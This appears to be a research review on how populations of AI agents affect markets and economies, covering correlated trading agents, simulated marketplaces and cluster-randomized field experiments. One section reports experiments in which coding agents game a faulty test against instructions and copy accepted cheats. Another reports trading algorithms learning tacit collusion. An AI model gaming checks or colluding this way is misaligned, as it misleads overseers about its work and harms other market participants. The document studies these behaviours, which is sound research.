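Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, modelled AI agents that manage savings for large numbers of clients. The agents invest in 20 large American companies, and their trades move prices. To make the market realistic, he resampled 8,312 days of real share returns from 1990 to 2022. Each agent's opinion of a share has one part common to all AI models, one part specific to its own model and one part specific to its client. The correlation between two agents' opinions is then

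$$r = (1-h)\,\big[\rho + (1-\rho)H\big].$$

Here $h$ is the share of the variation that is specific to clients, which Kohli sets at 0.4, and $\rho$ is the share of the remaining variation that is common, which he sets at 0.48 based on Ross and colleagues' measurement. $H$, the sum of the squares of the AI companies' market shares, measures concentration. One company had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use in September 2026, so $H$ is 0.66 and $r$ is about 0.49. The agents' opinions are therefore equivalent to those of about two independent investors, however many clients the agents serve. Splitting the market equally among more companies would raise that number to at most about 3.5.

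Chatbot use is an imperfect measure of which models manage savings. If we use business spending on AI models instead, $H$ is about 0.28 and the number of independent investors is 2.7. With either measure, the shared part of the opinions sets a lower limit on the risk, and adding more AI companies can't remove that limit.

In Kohli's simulations, more concentration among AI companies did not make market-wide sell-offs worse. Replacing today's unequal market with ten equal AI companies changed the severity of sell-offs by 0.2%, well within the margin of error. Agents with the same opinion mostly sell one stock to buy another, so the market as a whole barely moves. The sell-offs came from automatic safety rules that made agents sell when prices became volatile or when a client had lost 15%. Varying these rules between clients, spreading large sales over five days and capping the agents' trading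 under stress reduced the severity of sell-offs by 63%.

Concentration did matter when one company's model was wrong. Kohli made one model too pessimistic for five days. When 80% of agents used it, prices fell by about 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when it was one of ten models with equal market shares. When every model made the same mistake, prices fell by 1.2–1.3% whatever their market shares.

He also concludes that concentration leads agents to crowd into the same individual shares, but his test gives this little support. With ten equal companies, the resulting price distortions were about 1% smaller in his main version of the market, and 5% smaller when agents held stronger opinions.

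Kohli also tested which measurements predict sell-offs by simulating 240 economies with different settings and using the first half of each to forecast how severe sell-offs would be in the second half. In the economies he held back for testing, provider concentration explained none of the variation in severity, while an index based on the agents' total trading, market volatility and how strongly trades move prices explained 56%. This agrees with the case for forecasting totals, though the average error was 0.39 percentage points when the typical loss was 0.87%. The result is also a best case, as in Adams and colleagues' simulated ecosystems, because the form of the index came from the same model that produced the data.

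Kohli replayed real share prices with agents managing 10% of the market, and found that whether they made a crash worse or milder depended on how fast it developed. In 2020, when prices collapsed within weeks, the agents deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. In the slower crash of 2008, the lowest point was 1.5 points higher with agents than without, because they sold early and bought back before the bottom. But his agents follow fixed rules, and no other investor learns to anticipate them. Real traders might sell ahead of the agents and make the fall worse, or buy from them and soften it.

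The number of agents can matter as much as their rules. In another simulation, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) exposed agents running on the same model to a single headline. In one version, 200 agents crashed the market in 4% of runs, and 400 crashed it in every run. It took more agents to crash deeper markets, where each sale moves the price less. A forecaster who correctly predicts that every agent will sell could therefore still be wrong about a crash if she doesn't know how many agents there are or how many buyers they will find.

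### Speculators that learn to act together

Trading algorithms can also coordinate without anyone telling them to. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated speculators that have private information about an asset and learn by trial and error how heavily to trade on it. If they all trade heavily, the price quickly reflects their information and their profits disappear. The algorithms learned to trade less heavily, which kept their profits above the competitive level, and they did this without communicating or making an agreement.

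They did this in two ways, which Goldstein (2026) calls "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". In the first, a speculator responds to price movements that suggest a rival has traded too heavily, which makes heavy trading unprofitable. In the second, which occurs when prices are very noisy, the algorithms give up on heavy trading too soon after bad results, much like the investors with the hot stove effect. In both cases, the market became less liquid and prices revealed less about the asset's value, which would make them less useful to forecasters.

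*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a later paper by the same researchers, studies speculators that plan ahead. The market also has trend followers, as well as arbitrageurs who bet against wrong prices but have limited means to do so. The speculators can learn to buy together, which attracts the trend followers and creates a bubble, and then to sell together. An outsider who understood this could predict that a crash would follow the rise, though publishing a date could make the crash come sooner.

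No one has yet shown that AI agents do this in real markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, found no study that recorded coordination between firms in a live market. It also describes experiments by the US Federal Reserve in which language models followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. This is encouraging, but agents that ignore each other will still sell together if they run on the same model and read the same bad news.

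### What financial authorities are testing

In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that common technologies and providers were deepening the connections between financial firms. It added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control individual agents and the interactions among them. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee thinks agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each one works as intended. It also thinks their use in the most important parts of the financial system is limited so far. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of firms said they used agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% used agents with broad autonomy.

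The Bank of England has been running simulations to find out more. Its deputy governor Sarah Breeden told Parliament in April that the tests would focus on herding that could worsen sell-offs (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). The Bank is also working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, on a simulated market described in BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). The project will compare language models that manage portfolios with simpler managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less correlated. It was still under way in June.

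The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, raised similar concerns in 2024. Li and Bandyopadhyay cite its assessment as emphasising concentration among AI providers and the risk of correlated behaviour. Business Quarter reports that the board has since drawn up 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly, in areas such as management oversight, testing and incident response. A firm can check most of these practices on its own, but it can't tell from its own records whether its agents will sell at the same time as other firms' agents.

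Regulators could measure this without seeing individual clients' trades. Kohli points out that if each agent's trades are scaled to have a variance of 1, the variance of their total is

$$N + N(N-1)\,r.$$

If 10,000 agents trade independently, the variance of their combined trades is 10,000 times that of a single agent's trades. If the average correlation between agents, $r$, is 0.1, it is about 10 million times as large. Firms would need to share only their totals, and the regulator could calculate $r$ from how much the combined total varies. But a value measured in calm months could be far too low for a crisis, when the agents' safety rules all respond to the same falling prices.

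### Which forecasts become easier

The effect of similarity depends on whether the forecaster can test the agents first. In the invented market, suppose the agents' direct cost to small sellers varies by model, with an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Small sellers still gain 0.42 through the losses of large sellers, so they gain overall if the agents' average direct cost is below 0.42. If the agents run on thousands of unrelated models, their average cost will be very close to 0.3, and the forecaster can predict a gain for small sellers without testing any model.

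Now suppose that the costs of any two agents have a 0.5 correlation, close to what Ross and colleagues found for trading decisions. The average cost then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, however many agents there are. If costs follow a bell curve, small sellers have about a 20% chance of losing. But if one model runs nearly all the agents, the forecaster can test that model. If the test shows that its agents directly cost small sellers 0.45, she can warn them of a net loss of 0.03 before the agents spread. She has to test again when the next model replaces it.

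Similarity therefore makes it easier to predict how agents will respond to situations that forecasters can reproduce in a test, such as a price cut or a particular headline. It makes totals harder to predict when nobody has tested the agents or knows what news they will receive, because their errors no longer cancel. It also makes the size of rare sell-offs harder to predict, and trading on ordinary days gives little warning of them. In Kohli's simulated market, annual volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of all shares, so a forecaster who watched only volatility would hardly have noticed them.

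## Whether trials with few agents show what many will do

Testing a model on its own shows how its agents respond to a price cut or a headline, but it may not show how they will affect one another, or anyone else, once thousands of them share a market. Ecologists have the same difficulty with animals, which are harder to experiment on. At Kluane, only one site had both the fence and the extra food, and nobody could run the decade again. With AI agents, a researcher can make copies, put them in the same situation many times and record every message. Simulated markets are also useful because, according to the announcement of one such market, Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, researchers can't safely answer questions about fairness and manipulation in live markets.

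In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company asked 69 employees what they wanted to buy and sell, then let AI agents bargain for them in four copies of the same market. In the one copy that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Every agent in two of the copies ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or a smaller model, Haiku 4.5. The same broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Rerunning the market separated the effect of the model from the effect of the bicycle, which sales records from a single market could not have done.

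### Three sellers or a hundred

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated markets with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. Each customer agent looked for the cheapest restaurant or contractor that met all of its customer's requirements. The researchers valued a fully met request at twice the average price of the items and a partly met one at zero, so they could compare customers' total gains with the best possible result.

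When the software gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to that best result. With ordinary search, going from 3 results to 100 reduced customers' gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to do little reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A trial with three sellers would therefore have overstated how well most of these agents do among a hundred.

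The agents also accepted the first offer they received in 60–100% of cases, so a business gained far more by replying quickly than by offering a better deal. In a real market, sellers would notice this and invest in faster replies. Bansal and colleagues point out that their agents could not learn from earlier rounds, so the simulation measured the bias but not how sellers would respond to it.

Later studies have tested related biases rather than repeating the experiment. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels and showed each choice in both orders. Five models, all fairly small, took the first hotel at least 88% of the time, while the other 23 chose based on the hotels themselves. The models saw all the hotels at once and never had to decide whether to wait for another offer, so this result may not hold when offers arrive one at a time. The leading models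 in the 2025 simulation were also little affected by the order of a list. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), however, found a strong bias towards the first option in AI shopping agents.

### A press on a simulated town

Regmi and colleagues came closer to a press experiment by keeping tourist arrivals at a low, medium or high level throughout each run. They modelled their town of 100 AI agents on the lakeside district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 businesses and 3,981 priced menu items. The agents worked shifts, shopped and in some cases owned businesses, where they could set prices and pay wages. The researchers did eight or nine runs at each level of arrivals and tracked every rupee. Most runs used the model Qwen3.8-27B and lasted two simulated weeks.

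| Average per run | 0.5 tourists an hour | 6 tourists an hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist spending (rupees) | 87,639 | 1,133,633 | 12.9 |
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses making sales | 304 | 458 | 1.5 |
| Wages (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | 1.2 |

The small differences in wages and repricing could easily be due to chance. The table also suggests little indirect effect on revenue. If residents account for the revenue that tourists don't, their spending hardly changed, from about 201,700 rupees with few tourists to 203,400 with many, while tourists spent an extra million. The extra tourists raised business revenue but had no clear effect beyond that, and almost all of the net effect on revenue was direct.

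A second experiment tested whether agents would spend extra money. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, who had spent 3–4% of it 311 simulated hours later. Human households typically spend 20–50% of a windfall. So even if owners had raised wages, workers would probably have kept most of the extra pay.

Two weeks is a short time for wages to change. The researchers also ran the town for 12 weeks four times and for 26 weeks once. The correlation between agents' wealth rankings at the start and the end fell from 0.964 after two weeks to 0.832 after 12 and 0.752 after 26, so rankings that had seemed fixed were slowly changing. These longer runs kept tourism at its medium level, so they don't show whether wages would eventually have followed revenue.

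Owners could have changed prices at any time but did so only about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that their design was partly responsible for prices staying fixed, and they suggest testing whether a reminder that wages can rise would restore the missing link. With gpt-oss-20b instead of Qwen, median wealth was 22.9% lower, and 62.4% more agents moved from one fifth of the wealth ranking to another. Although the near-zero links are good evidence about how Qwen agents behave with these instructions, they are poor evidence about Pokhara.

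### From measured roles to an indirect effect

In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) tested whether measuring agents separately is enough to calculate how they will affect people who don't use them. They simulated a car rental market in which six AI sellers charged a daily rate of about $70 plus two avoidable fees. They first measured each role in isolation. For example, renters cancelled an unwanted extra in time on 36% of rentals, and on 97% if an assistant could act for them. They put these measurements into a simple rule-based model of the market, which forecast that sellers would replace the lost fees with higher daily rates, so people without assistants would pay $3.60 a day more.

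In 30 markets where AI models played all the roles, that cost came to about $0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from -$0.60 to +$1.30, so it remains uncertain whether people without assistants lose or gain. The first ten markets alone gave a cost of $1.70 that seemed distinguishable from zero, but the next 20 gave a small saving. The forecast was right about the direction of the sellers' responses but exaggerated their size. Sellers raised their rates by $4.40 rather than the forecast $9.60, and they lowered or dropped fees for everyone.

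Huang and Xiao also froze the sellers' behaviour in some copies of each simulated market, which is impossible in a real market, to isolate the direct effect of the assistants. People with assistants saved $13.70 a day when sellers were frozen and $8.70 when they could adapt. A trial in which only the buyers change would therefore have overstated the lasting saving by more than half.

### Links that appear only under scarcity

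A trial can also miss a link because its setting gives agents no reason to form one. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) put six agents in a world where they used up energy each day and stopped when they ran out. The agents could talk, vote and give each other energy, but nobody told them to trade. When the world had no productive work, they exchanged 83 messages but transferred no energy.

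The researchers then added three paid cybersecurity puzzles a day, too few for everyone. Across 12 such worlds, agents made 86 transfers. Thirty-four went to agents who could not otherwise have paid the next day's energy charge, and 30 of those recipients survived it. Some agents made loans, and some exchanged votes for access to work. In half of the worlds, the election winner decided who worked, which made the distribution of work and energy more unequal than in the worlds where a computer assigned tasks at random.

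The comparison with the workless world is weak, because there was only one such world and two of the 12 worlds with work had no transfers either. A more convincing comparison is between four worlds where running out of energy had no consequences, in which agents made one transfer, and matched worlds where it had consequences, in which they made 41. Agents in the four worlds without consequences still competed for work and traded votes for it. Someone who had tested the same agents without scarcity would have entered a zero in the interaction matrix for a link that scarcity creates.

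### Cheating alone and in a group

The clearest case in which trials of lone agents wrongly predicted what many would do involves cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which AI agents wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents to report a task if it was impossible and forbade them to write code aimed at a particular test.

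When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of each teammate's submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Of the agents who saw a cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Part of the difference between teams and lone agents came from their instructions rather than from having teammates. A third of team members cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team members who weren't given it.

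Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated as well. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% did if the system had accepted the cheat. Cheating also carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, where 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of the others. This carryover largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

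Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw six neighbours' work without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other 191 that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

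The planted cheater can't have caused all of this directly. It had at most six neighbours among those 191 agents, or 3%, so most of the first 11% to cheat had never seen its work. A follow-up experiment suggests that seeing honest teammates fail was another cause, because 14% of agents cheated after seeing six of them fail and none cheated when the record was empty. The task also mattered. On a second programming problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule.

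Team size alone made little difference. When the record was empty, none of the 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and only 2 of the 159 in teams of 256 did. The tests of lone agents predicted group behaviour poorly because they left out what agents see in a group. A test with two agents and one accepted cheat would have revealed most of the effect. But a tester would have to think of including the cheat, and in a market she may not know which behaviour will spread among agents.

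### When numbers do matter

In other experiments, group size changed the outcome. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had pairs of agents choose between two words and rewarded them for matching, until the whole group used one word. A single Llama agent tended to choose "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For the largest groups, the researchers used recorded choice probabilities instead of running the models. Large groups were easier to predict than small ones, but a prediction based on a trial with too few agents could be wrong.

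Some behaviour carries over from small groups to larger ones. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly agents follow the majority in groups of 20 to 500. In all three models tested, the pattern kept the same form as groups grew, and the tendency to follow the majority stayed the same or grew slightly stronger.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, give a simple account of how a small population can shrink while a larger one grows. In their model, a population of $N$ agents repeatedly makes a joint attempt to add new members:

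$$\tau\frac{dN}{dt} = N\,\big[\kappa\,p(N) - \mu\big].$$

Here $\tau$ is the time an attempt takes, $p(N)$ is its chance of success, $\kappa$ is the number of new agents per existing agent after a success, and $\mu$ is the share of agents lost during each attempt. The population grows if $p(N)$ is above $\mu/\kappa$. If agents worked separately, the chance of success would be the same at every size, so the population would either always grow or always shrink. When they share what they find, the chance of success rises with $N$, because the chance of failure, $1-p(N)$, shrinks:

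$$\frac{1-p(N)}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} = \left(\frac{N_{\text{ref}}}{N}\right)^{\beta}.$$

In this formula $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the success rate measured in a trial with $N_{\text{ref}}$ agents, and $\beta$ is how much they gain from working together. The population stops shrinking at

$$N_{\text{crit}} = N_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{1-\mu/\kappa}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires 20%, and $\beta$ is 0.035. The threshold is then $16\times(0.9/0.8)^{1/0.035}\approx 463$ agents. Taking $\kappa=0.5$ and $\mu=0.1$ gives these growth rates:

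| Agents | Chance of success | Growth per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | −5.0% |
| 100 | 15.6% | −2.2% |
| 463 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +1.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +4.1% |

In what ecologists call a strong Allee effect, a population shrinks if it falls below a certain size. The effect is named after Warder Allee, who found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone. Shopping agents might show a similar effect if they pooled what they learned about prices, because a larger network would find better deals and attract more users. A pilot with a few hundred users could then lose them, even if a launch with thousands would have spread.

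Crawley and Tanaka propose adding agents in steps, in controlled settings, and measuring the success rate at each population size before adding more. They call this population pacing, and would repeat the measurements for every new generation of models. In the example, a tester who went from 16 agents to 100 would see the decline slow from 5.0% to 2.2%, which is a useful warning.

Estimating the threshold from small populations alone would be much harder. With 8 agents, the same formula gives a success rate of 7.8%. A tester who measured 8.3% would put the threshold at about 1,220, and if she measured 7.3%, she would put it at about 250. Even with 900 attempts, the standard error would be nearly one percentage point, so she would need many thousands of attempts to estimate the threshold with any accuracy.

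The formula also assumes that neither new members nor the resources they need ever run out, and that the share lost is the same at every size. Crawley and Tanaka call it a toy theory and don't claim that any existing population is near such a threshold. Real changes may also be more abrupt than this curve suggests. In the simulated financial market where 200 agents rarely caused a crash and 400 always did, a tester who doubled the population at each step would have had almost no warning.

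### Stand-ins for people, firms and law

A simulation can include the same agents that a company plans to release, so it can measure links between agents fairly directly. It usually has to use stand-ins for shoppers, workers and firms, and these often behave oddly. Huang and Xiao's simulated renters read the small print on 82.5% of days, while field tracking has found that at most 1% of real shoppers open a licence agreement. The residents of the simulated Pokhara saved nearly everything they received. The missing links in the town and the small burden in the rental market may partly be due to these habits.

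Laws can also affect AI agents differently from the people they stand in for. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets for services such as repairs, where the buyer can't tell what work was needed. In single encounters, the AI agents cooperated much less successfully than people had in similar experiments, and markets often broke down unless sellers were liable for poor service. In repeated encounters, a few sellers took more of the market than in the human experiments, and it was less clear which rules made participants better off. A regulator who tested a liability rule only on simulated buyers could therefore misjudge how it would affect real buyers.

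Adding more agents does not remove this problem. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated society that was open to the public and had tens of thousands of agents. Its prices had some of the statistical patterns of real markets, such as occasional extreme changes and stretches of calm and of turbulence. But many different markets share these patterns, so matching them doesn't show that the society would respond to a press as a real economy would. The researchers' controlled experiments, which are better suited to testing causes, used only 80 agents per version.

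A separate objection is that any measured link may hold for only one model and not carry over to newer ones. Among the models Kireyev tested, the average price of the hotels they booked ranged from $247 to $393 a night when given the same options. Three versions of GPT-5.4 differed almost fivefold in how much they would pay for a better review score. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier version, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

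Some findings depend less on the choice of model than others. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) describes a simulated marketplace for inspections and errands, run with two models. Collecting documents had the lowest price with both, and the services ranked in a broadly similar order, but the prices themselves depended on the model. Rerunning a simulation with several models is inexpensive and can distinguish a ranking that holds across them from prices that don't, but it can't correct an error about people that all the models share. Anthropic's market avoided that error by using real people and their own belongings, but they were volunteers from one company with $100 each to spend, and no firm was trying to win their business.

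## Experiments that could measure net effects in an economy

When researchers can experiment on real shoppers and firms, they don't need stand-ins, and companies already run such experiments on a large scale. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) includes an online retail trial that compared AI-written and human-written advertising titles across 1.2 million products. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) tested an AI sales agent by randomly choosing which visitors to 100 websites could talk to it. Both are ordinary randomized trials, which assign a treatment by chance and compare the treated with the untreated.

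That comparison is misleading when the treatment also affects the untreated group, which statisticians call interference. For example, a product with a better title may attract buyers who would otherwise have bought a similar product with an ordinary title. Suppose that half the sellers in a town get AI pricing agents. Their income rises by 10, partly because they take customers from the other half, whose income falls by 4. Comparing the two halves gives an effect of 14, although sellers gained only 3 on average. The result would also be 14 if sellers with agents gained 4 and those without lost 10, an average loss of 3. Data from this town alone can't distinguish the two cases, because the agents affected every seller there.

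Interference can also hide a benefit. In a negotiation experiment, *Choose Your Agent* (2026) found that AI delegates helped even participants who didn't use them. Comparing users with non-users would have understated the gain, so the study compared non-users with people in groups that had no AI.

On a platform with buyers and sellers, an experimenter can avoid part of the problem by randomizing the scarcer side. Suppose 100 travellers each book one of 1,000 rooms. If the platform gives 500 rooms better photographs, travellers might book 80 of those and 20 of the others. Comparing the two groups would suggest that better photographs quadruple bookings, but the total is still 100. If the platform instead shows better photographs of every room to half the travellers, each traveller still books one room, and the trial correctly finds no effect on the total. *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided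 Platform Experiments* (Johari and Murthy, 2026) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, randomizing the scarcer side removes most of the bias in very unbalanced markets without a serious loss of precision. However, this design measures only the change in total bookings and doesn't show which owners lost bookings.

### Randomizing the share as well

To measure losses among the untreated, researchers need markets with different shares of treated people, including some where no one is treated. *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026) describes the two-stage design that provides these markets. Researchers first randomly assign each market a share of people to treat, such as 25% or 75%, and then randomly choose who within the market gets the treatment.

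In the pricing example, suppose that losses grow in proportion to the share of sellers with agents. All changes below are relative to towns without any:

| Share with agents | Change for sellers with agents | Change for sellers without | Effect an ordinary trial reports | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +12 | −2 | 14 | +1.5 |
| 50% | +10 | −4 | 14 | +3 |
| 75% | +8 | −6 | 14 | +4.5 |
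| 100% | +6 | none left | no comparison possible | +6 |

Repeating the ordinary trial in more towns would keep giving 14, and that figure would look increasingly certain, but a full release would bring sellers less than half as much.

### Job-search help in France

In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) used the two-stage design to find out whether helping some job seekers harmed others. The French government was paying private agencies to give intensive help to graduates under 30 who had been looking for work for at least six months. The researchers sorted 235 local job markets into 47 groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly assigned one market to offer the help to 0% of eligible job seekers, one to 25%, one to 50%, one to 75% and one to 100%. They then randomly chose which job seekers would get the offer.

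Among people who were out of work at the start, those offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job eight months later than those in the same markets who weren't offered it. But the people who weren't offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than similar people in markets without the programme. The offer therefore improved people's chances by only about 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from zero, although an ordinary trial would have shown a gain of 2.5 points.

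About a third of those offered help accepted it. For every 1,000 who did, an analyst who ignored displacement would have counted 57 extra people in stable jobs. Compared with the untouched markets, the gain was only 36, and about 48 fewer untreated people had stable jobs, for a net loss of 12 jobs. Crépon and colleagues warn against taking that net loss literally, because the margin of error includes zero. The evidence of displacement is only moderately strong, and it came mostly from men, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. By 12 months, the programme's effects on employment had disappeared.

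A modeller would have had to guess how many jobs employers create when more people search effectively. In standard models of job search, employers open enough vacancies that nobody is displaced. If the number of jobs is fixed, every job one person gains comes at someone else's expense. In the experiment, displacement seemed to depend on the state of the economy. In weak job markets during the 2008 recession, untreated people's chances of a stable job fell by 7.7 percentage points, while elsewhere there was no clear effect.

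Untreated graduates did not clearly lose more where the treated share was higher, but the design made such a pattern hard to detect. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so raising the treated share of graduates from 25% to 75% raised the treated share of all young job seekers by less than 10 percentage points. The researchers also had no data on the other 81%, who may have lost jobs to the treated graduates too.

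### Cash transfers in Kenya

In a cash-transfer experiment in rural Kenya, households that received no money gained from the transfers to others. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied payments by the charity GiveDirectly, which gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in three instalments over eight months. The researchers divided 653 villages into local groups and randomly chose whether two-thirds or one-third of the villages in each group would receive transfers. At the programme's peak, the money equalled about 16% of a year's GDP in the villages that received it.

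About a year and a half after the payments began, recipients were spending 13% more than they otherwise would have, and so were households that had received nothing. The extra income of these other households came mostly from wages, apparently because recipients' spending had brought local businesses more trade. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average, and by less than 1% even when payments peaked.

A simple comparison of villages would have shown no effect on businesses, because revenue was no higher in treated villages than in untreated ones. When Egger and colleagues allowed for money spent across village borders, they estimated that revenue had risen by 65% in treated villages and 48% in untreated ones. The average household lived within two kilometres of seven other villages, so its money easily reached their shops.

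Over 29 months, each dollar transferred added about $2.50 to local output, a figure economists call the multiplier. Anyone modeling this in advance would have had to guess how much more businesses could produce before they raised prices. Egger and colleagues suspect that many had capacity to spare, since the average business outside farming served 1.9 customers an hour. People spent about 76 cents of each extra dollar on local production, which in a simple textbook model implies a multiplier of $0.76/(1-0.76)\approx 3.2$. An earlier simulation had predicted 1.6 to 1.9. The experiment's estimate has a standard error of about 1.4, so it can't rule out either prediction. The evidence that non-recipients gained is much stronger than the evidence on how much output rose.

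The payments also stopped after eight months, which makes them closer to a pulse (a temporary change) than a press (a sustained one). A lasting flow of money might have led to new businesses or higher prices. Agents that stay in the market could likewise have effects that a short trial would miss.

### Two settings of one control

These experiments needed hundreds of local markets. A mathematical result from November 2026 suggests that, under strict conditions, a couple of measurements in one economy could be enough.

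Liang (2026), in *Mutual Linearity in Nonlinear Population Dynamics*, studied the Lotka-Volterra model that Botelho and colleagues fitted to their microcosms. Suppose that someone changes how one group grows, in any way and by any amount, but leaves the equations of all other groups alone. When the system settles, every other group's growth rate must again be zero. In this model, those conditions are straight-line equations, and the change hasn't touched them. With $n$ groups, there are $n-1$ such equations, which leave only a line of possible steady states:

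$$x^{*} = x_0^{*} + s\,b_k.$$

Here $x_0^{*}$ lists the original levels, $b_k$ gives the proportions in which all groups respond to a press on group $k$, and $s$ is a single number for how hard the change pushes. Even a complicated change affects only how far the system moves along the line. Two points determine a line, so measuring every group at two settings of one control shows how they will all respond at other settings. The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 first found this pattern in simulations, then derived the result under Liang's guidance.

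In the invented market, the control could be the number of agents that a platform admits. With no agents, incomes stay at their baseline. When agent trade is 0.5, large sellers lose 0.3 and small sellers gain 0.06. From these two measurements, an analyst could predict that doubling agent trade would double both changes, without knowing the strength of any link.

Measurements contain errors, and extending the line magnifies them. With measurements at 20% and 40% of a full release, the typical error in the forecast for 100% is five times the error in each measurement. Measuring at 0% and 50% reduces this to about 2.2 times. The market doesn't have to settle completely, because Liang shows that long-run averages follow the same line even when levels fluctuate chaotically, as long as no group dies out.

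### When agents enter the market

The rule still holds when the agents themselves enter. Without them, the other groups satisfy the same equations with agent trade set to zero, so an economy without agents also lies on the line. The rule fails when the agents cause some other group to enter or disappear.

Suppose large sellers' entire income in the invented market was 0.9 before the agents came. They lose 0.6 for every unit of agent trade, so they disappear when agent trade reaches 1.5. Until then, small sellers gain 0.12 per unit. After that, large sellers have no more income to lose, so small sellers' indirect gain stops growing and each further unit costs them 0.3. When agent trade reaches 2, small sellers' total gain is 0.03, while extending the original line would give 0.24.

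Such breaks were common in Liang's simulations. Liang varied the strength of one link over a wide range in random communities of five or eight species, and at least one species appeared or died out in 92% of the runs that kept a steady state throughout. The Kenyan experiment is more encouraging, because the number of businesses hardly changed even though their revenue rose by about half. A broad group such as "small sellers" is unlikely to vanish, but a narrow one, such as software makers who depend on visitors to their documentation, might. Even in a broad group, if the weakest shops close, the survivors may respond differently to agents.

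Simulated markets may understate how often participants leave. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, AI buyers kept approaching sellers even when they would have done better staying out.

The line also gives wrong predictions if agents change the links between other groups. In the version of the invented market where agents weaken the link between large and small sellers, a line through the results at agent trade levels of 0 and 0.4 predicts that small sellers will gain 0.06 at a level of 1. They actually lose 0.03. A third measurement at 0.8 would reveal the error, because small sellers' gain has disappeared at that level.

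The analyst also needs more measurements if the control acts on several groups at once. If a release independently changes the numbers of agents on four models, the analyst needs at least five settings instead of two. A change in how hard agents bargain with large sellers would count as acting on two groups, because it appears in the equations for both.

### A phased release

A government or company could combine these methods by releasing agents region by region. It would group regions with similar populations and industries, then randomly assign each region in a group a share of shoppers who may use an agent, from 0% to 100%. It would also randomly choose which shoppers get access. A platform without regions could randomize clusters of linked tasks instead. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026) proposes randomizing which clusters get a new software connection, and when, to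 see whether other agents in the same tasks benefit.

The shares need to be large enough to affect the market noticeably. In the French areas where every eligible graduate got an offer, the programme reached only about 7% of young job seekers, because 19% were eligible and about a third of them accepted. A release limited to subscribers of one assistant could also reach too few people.

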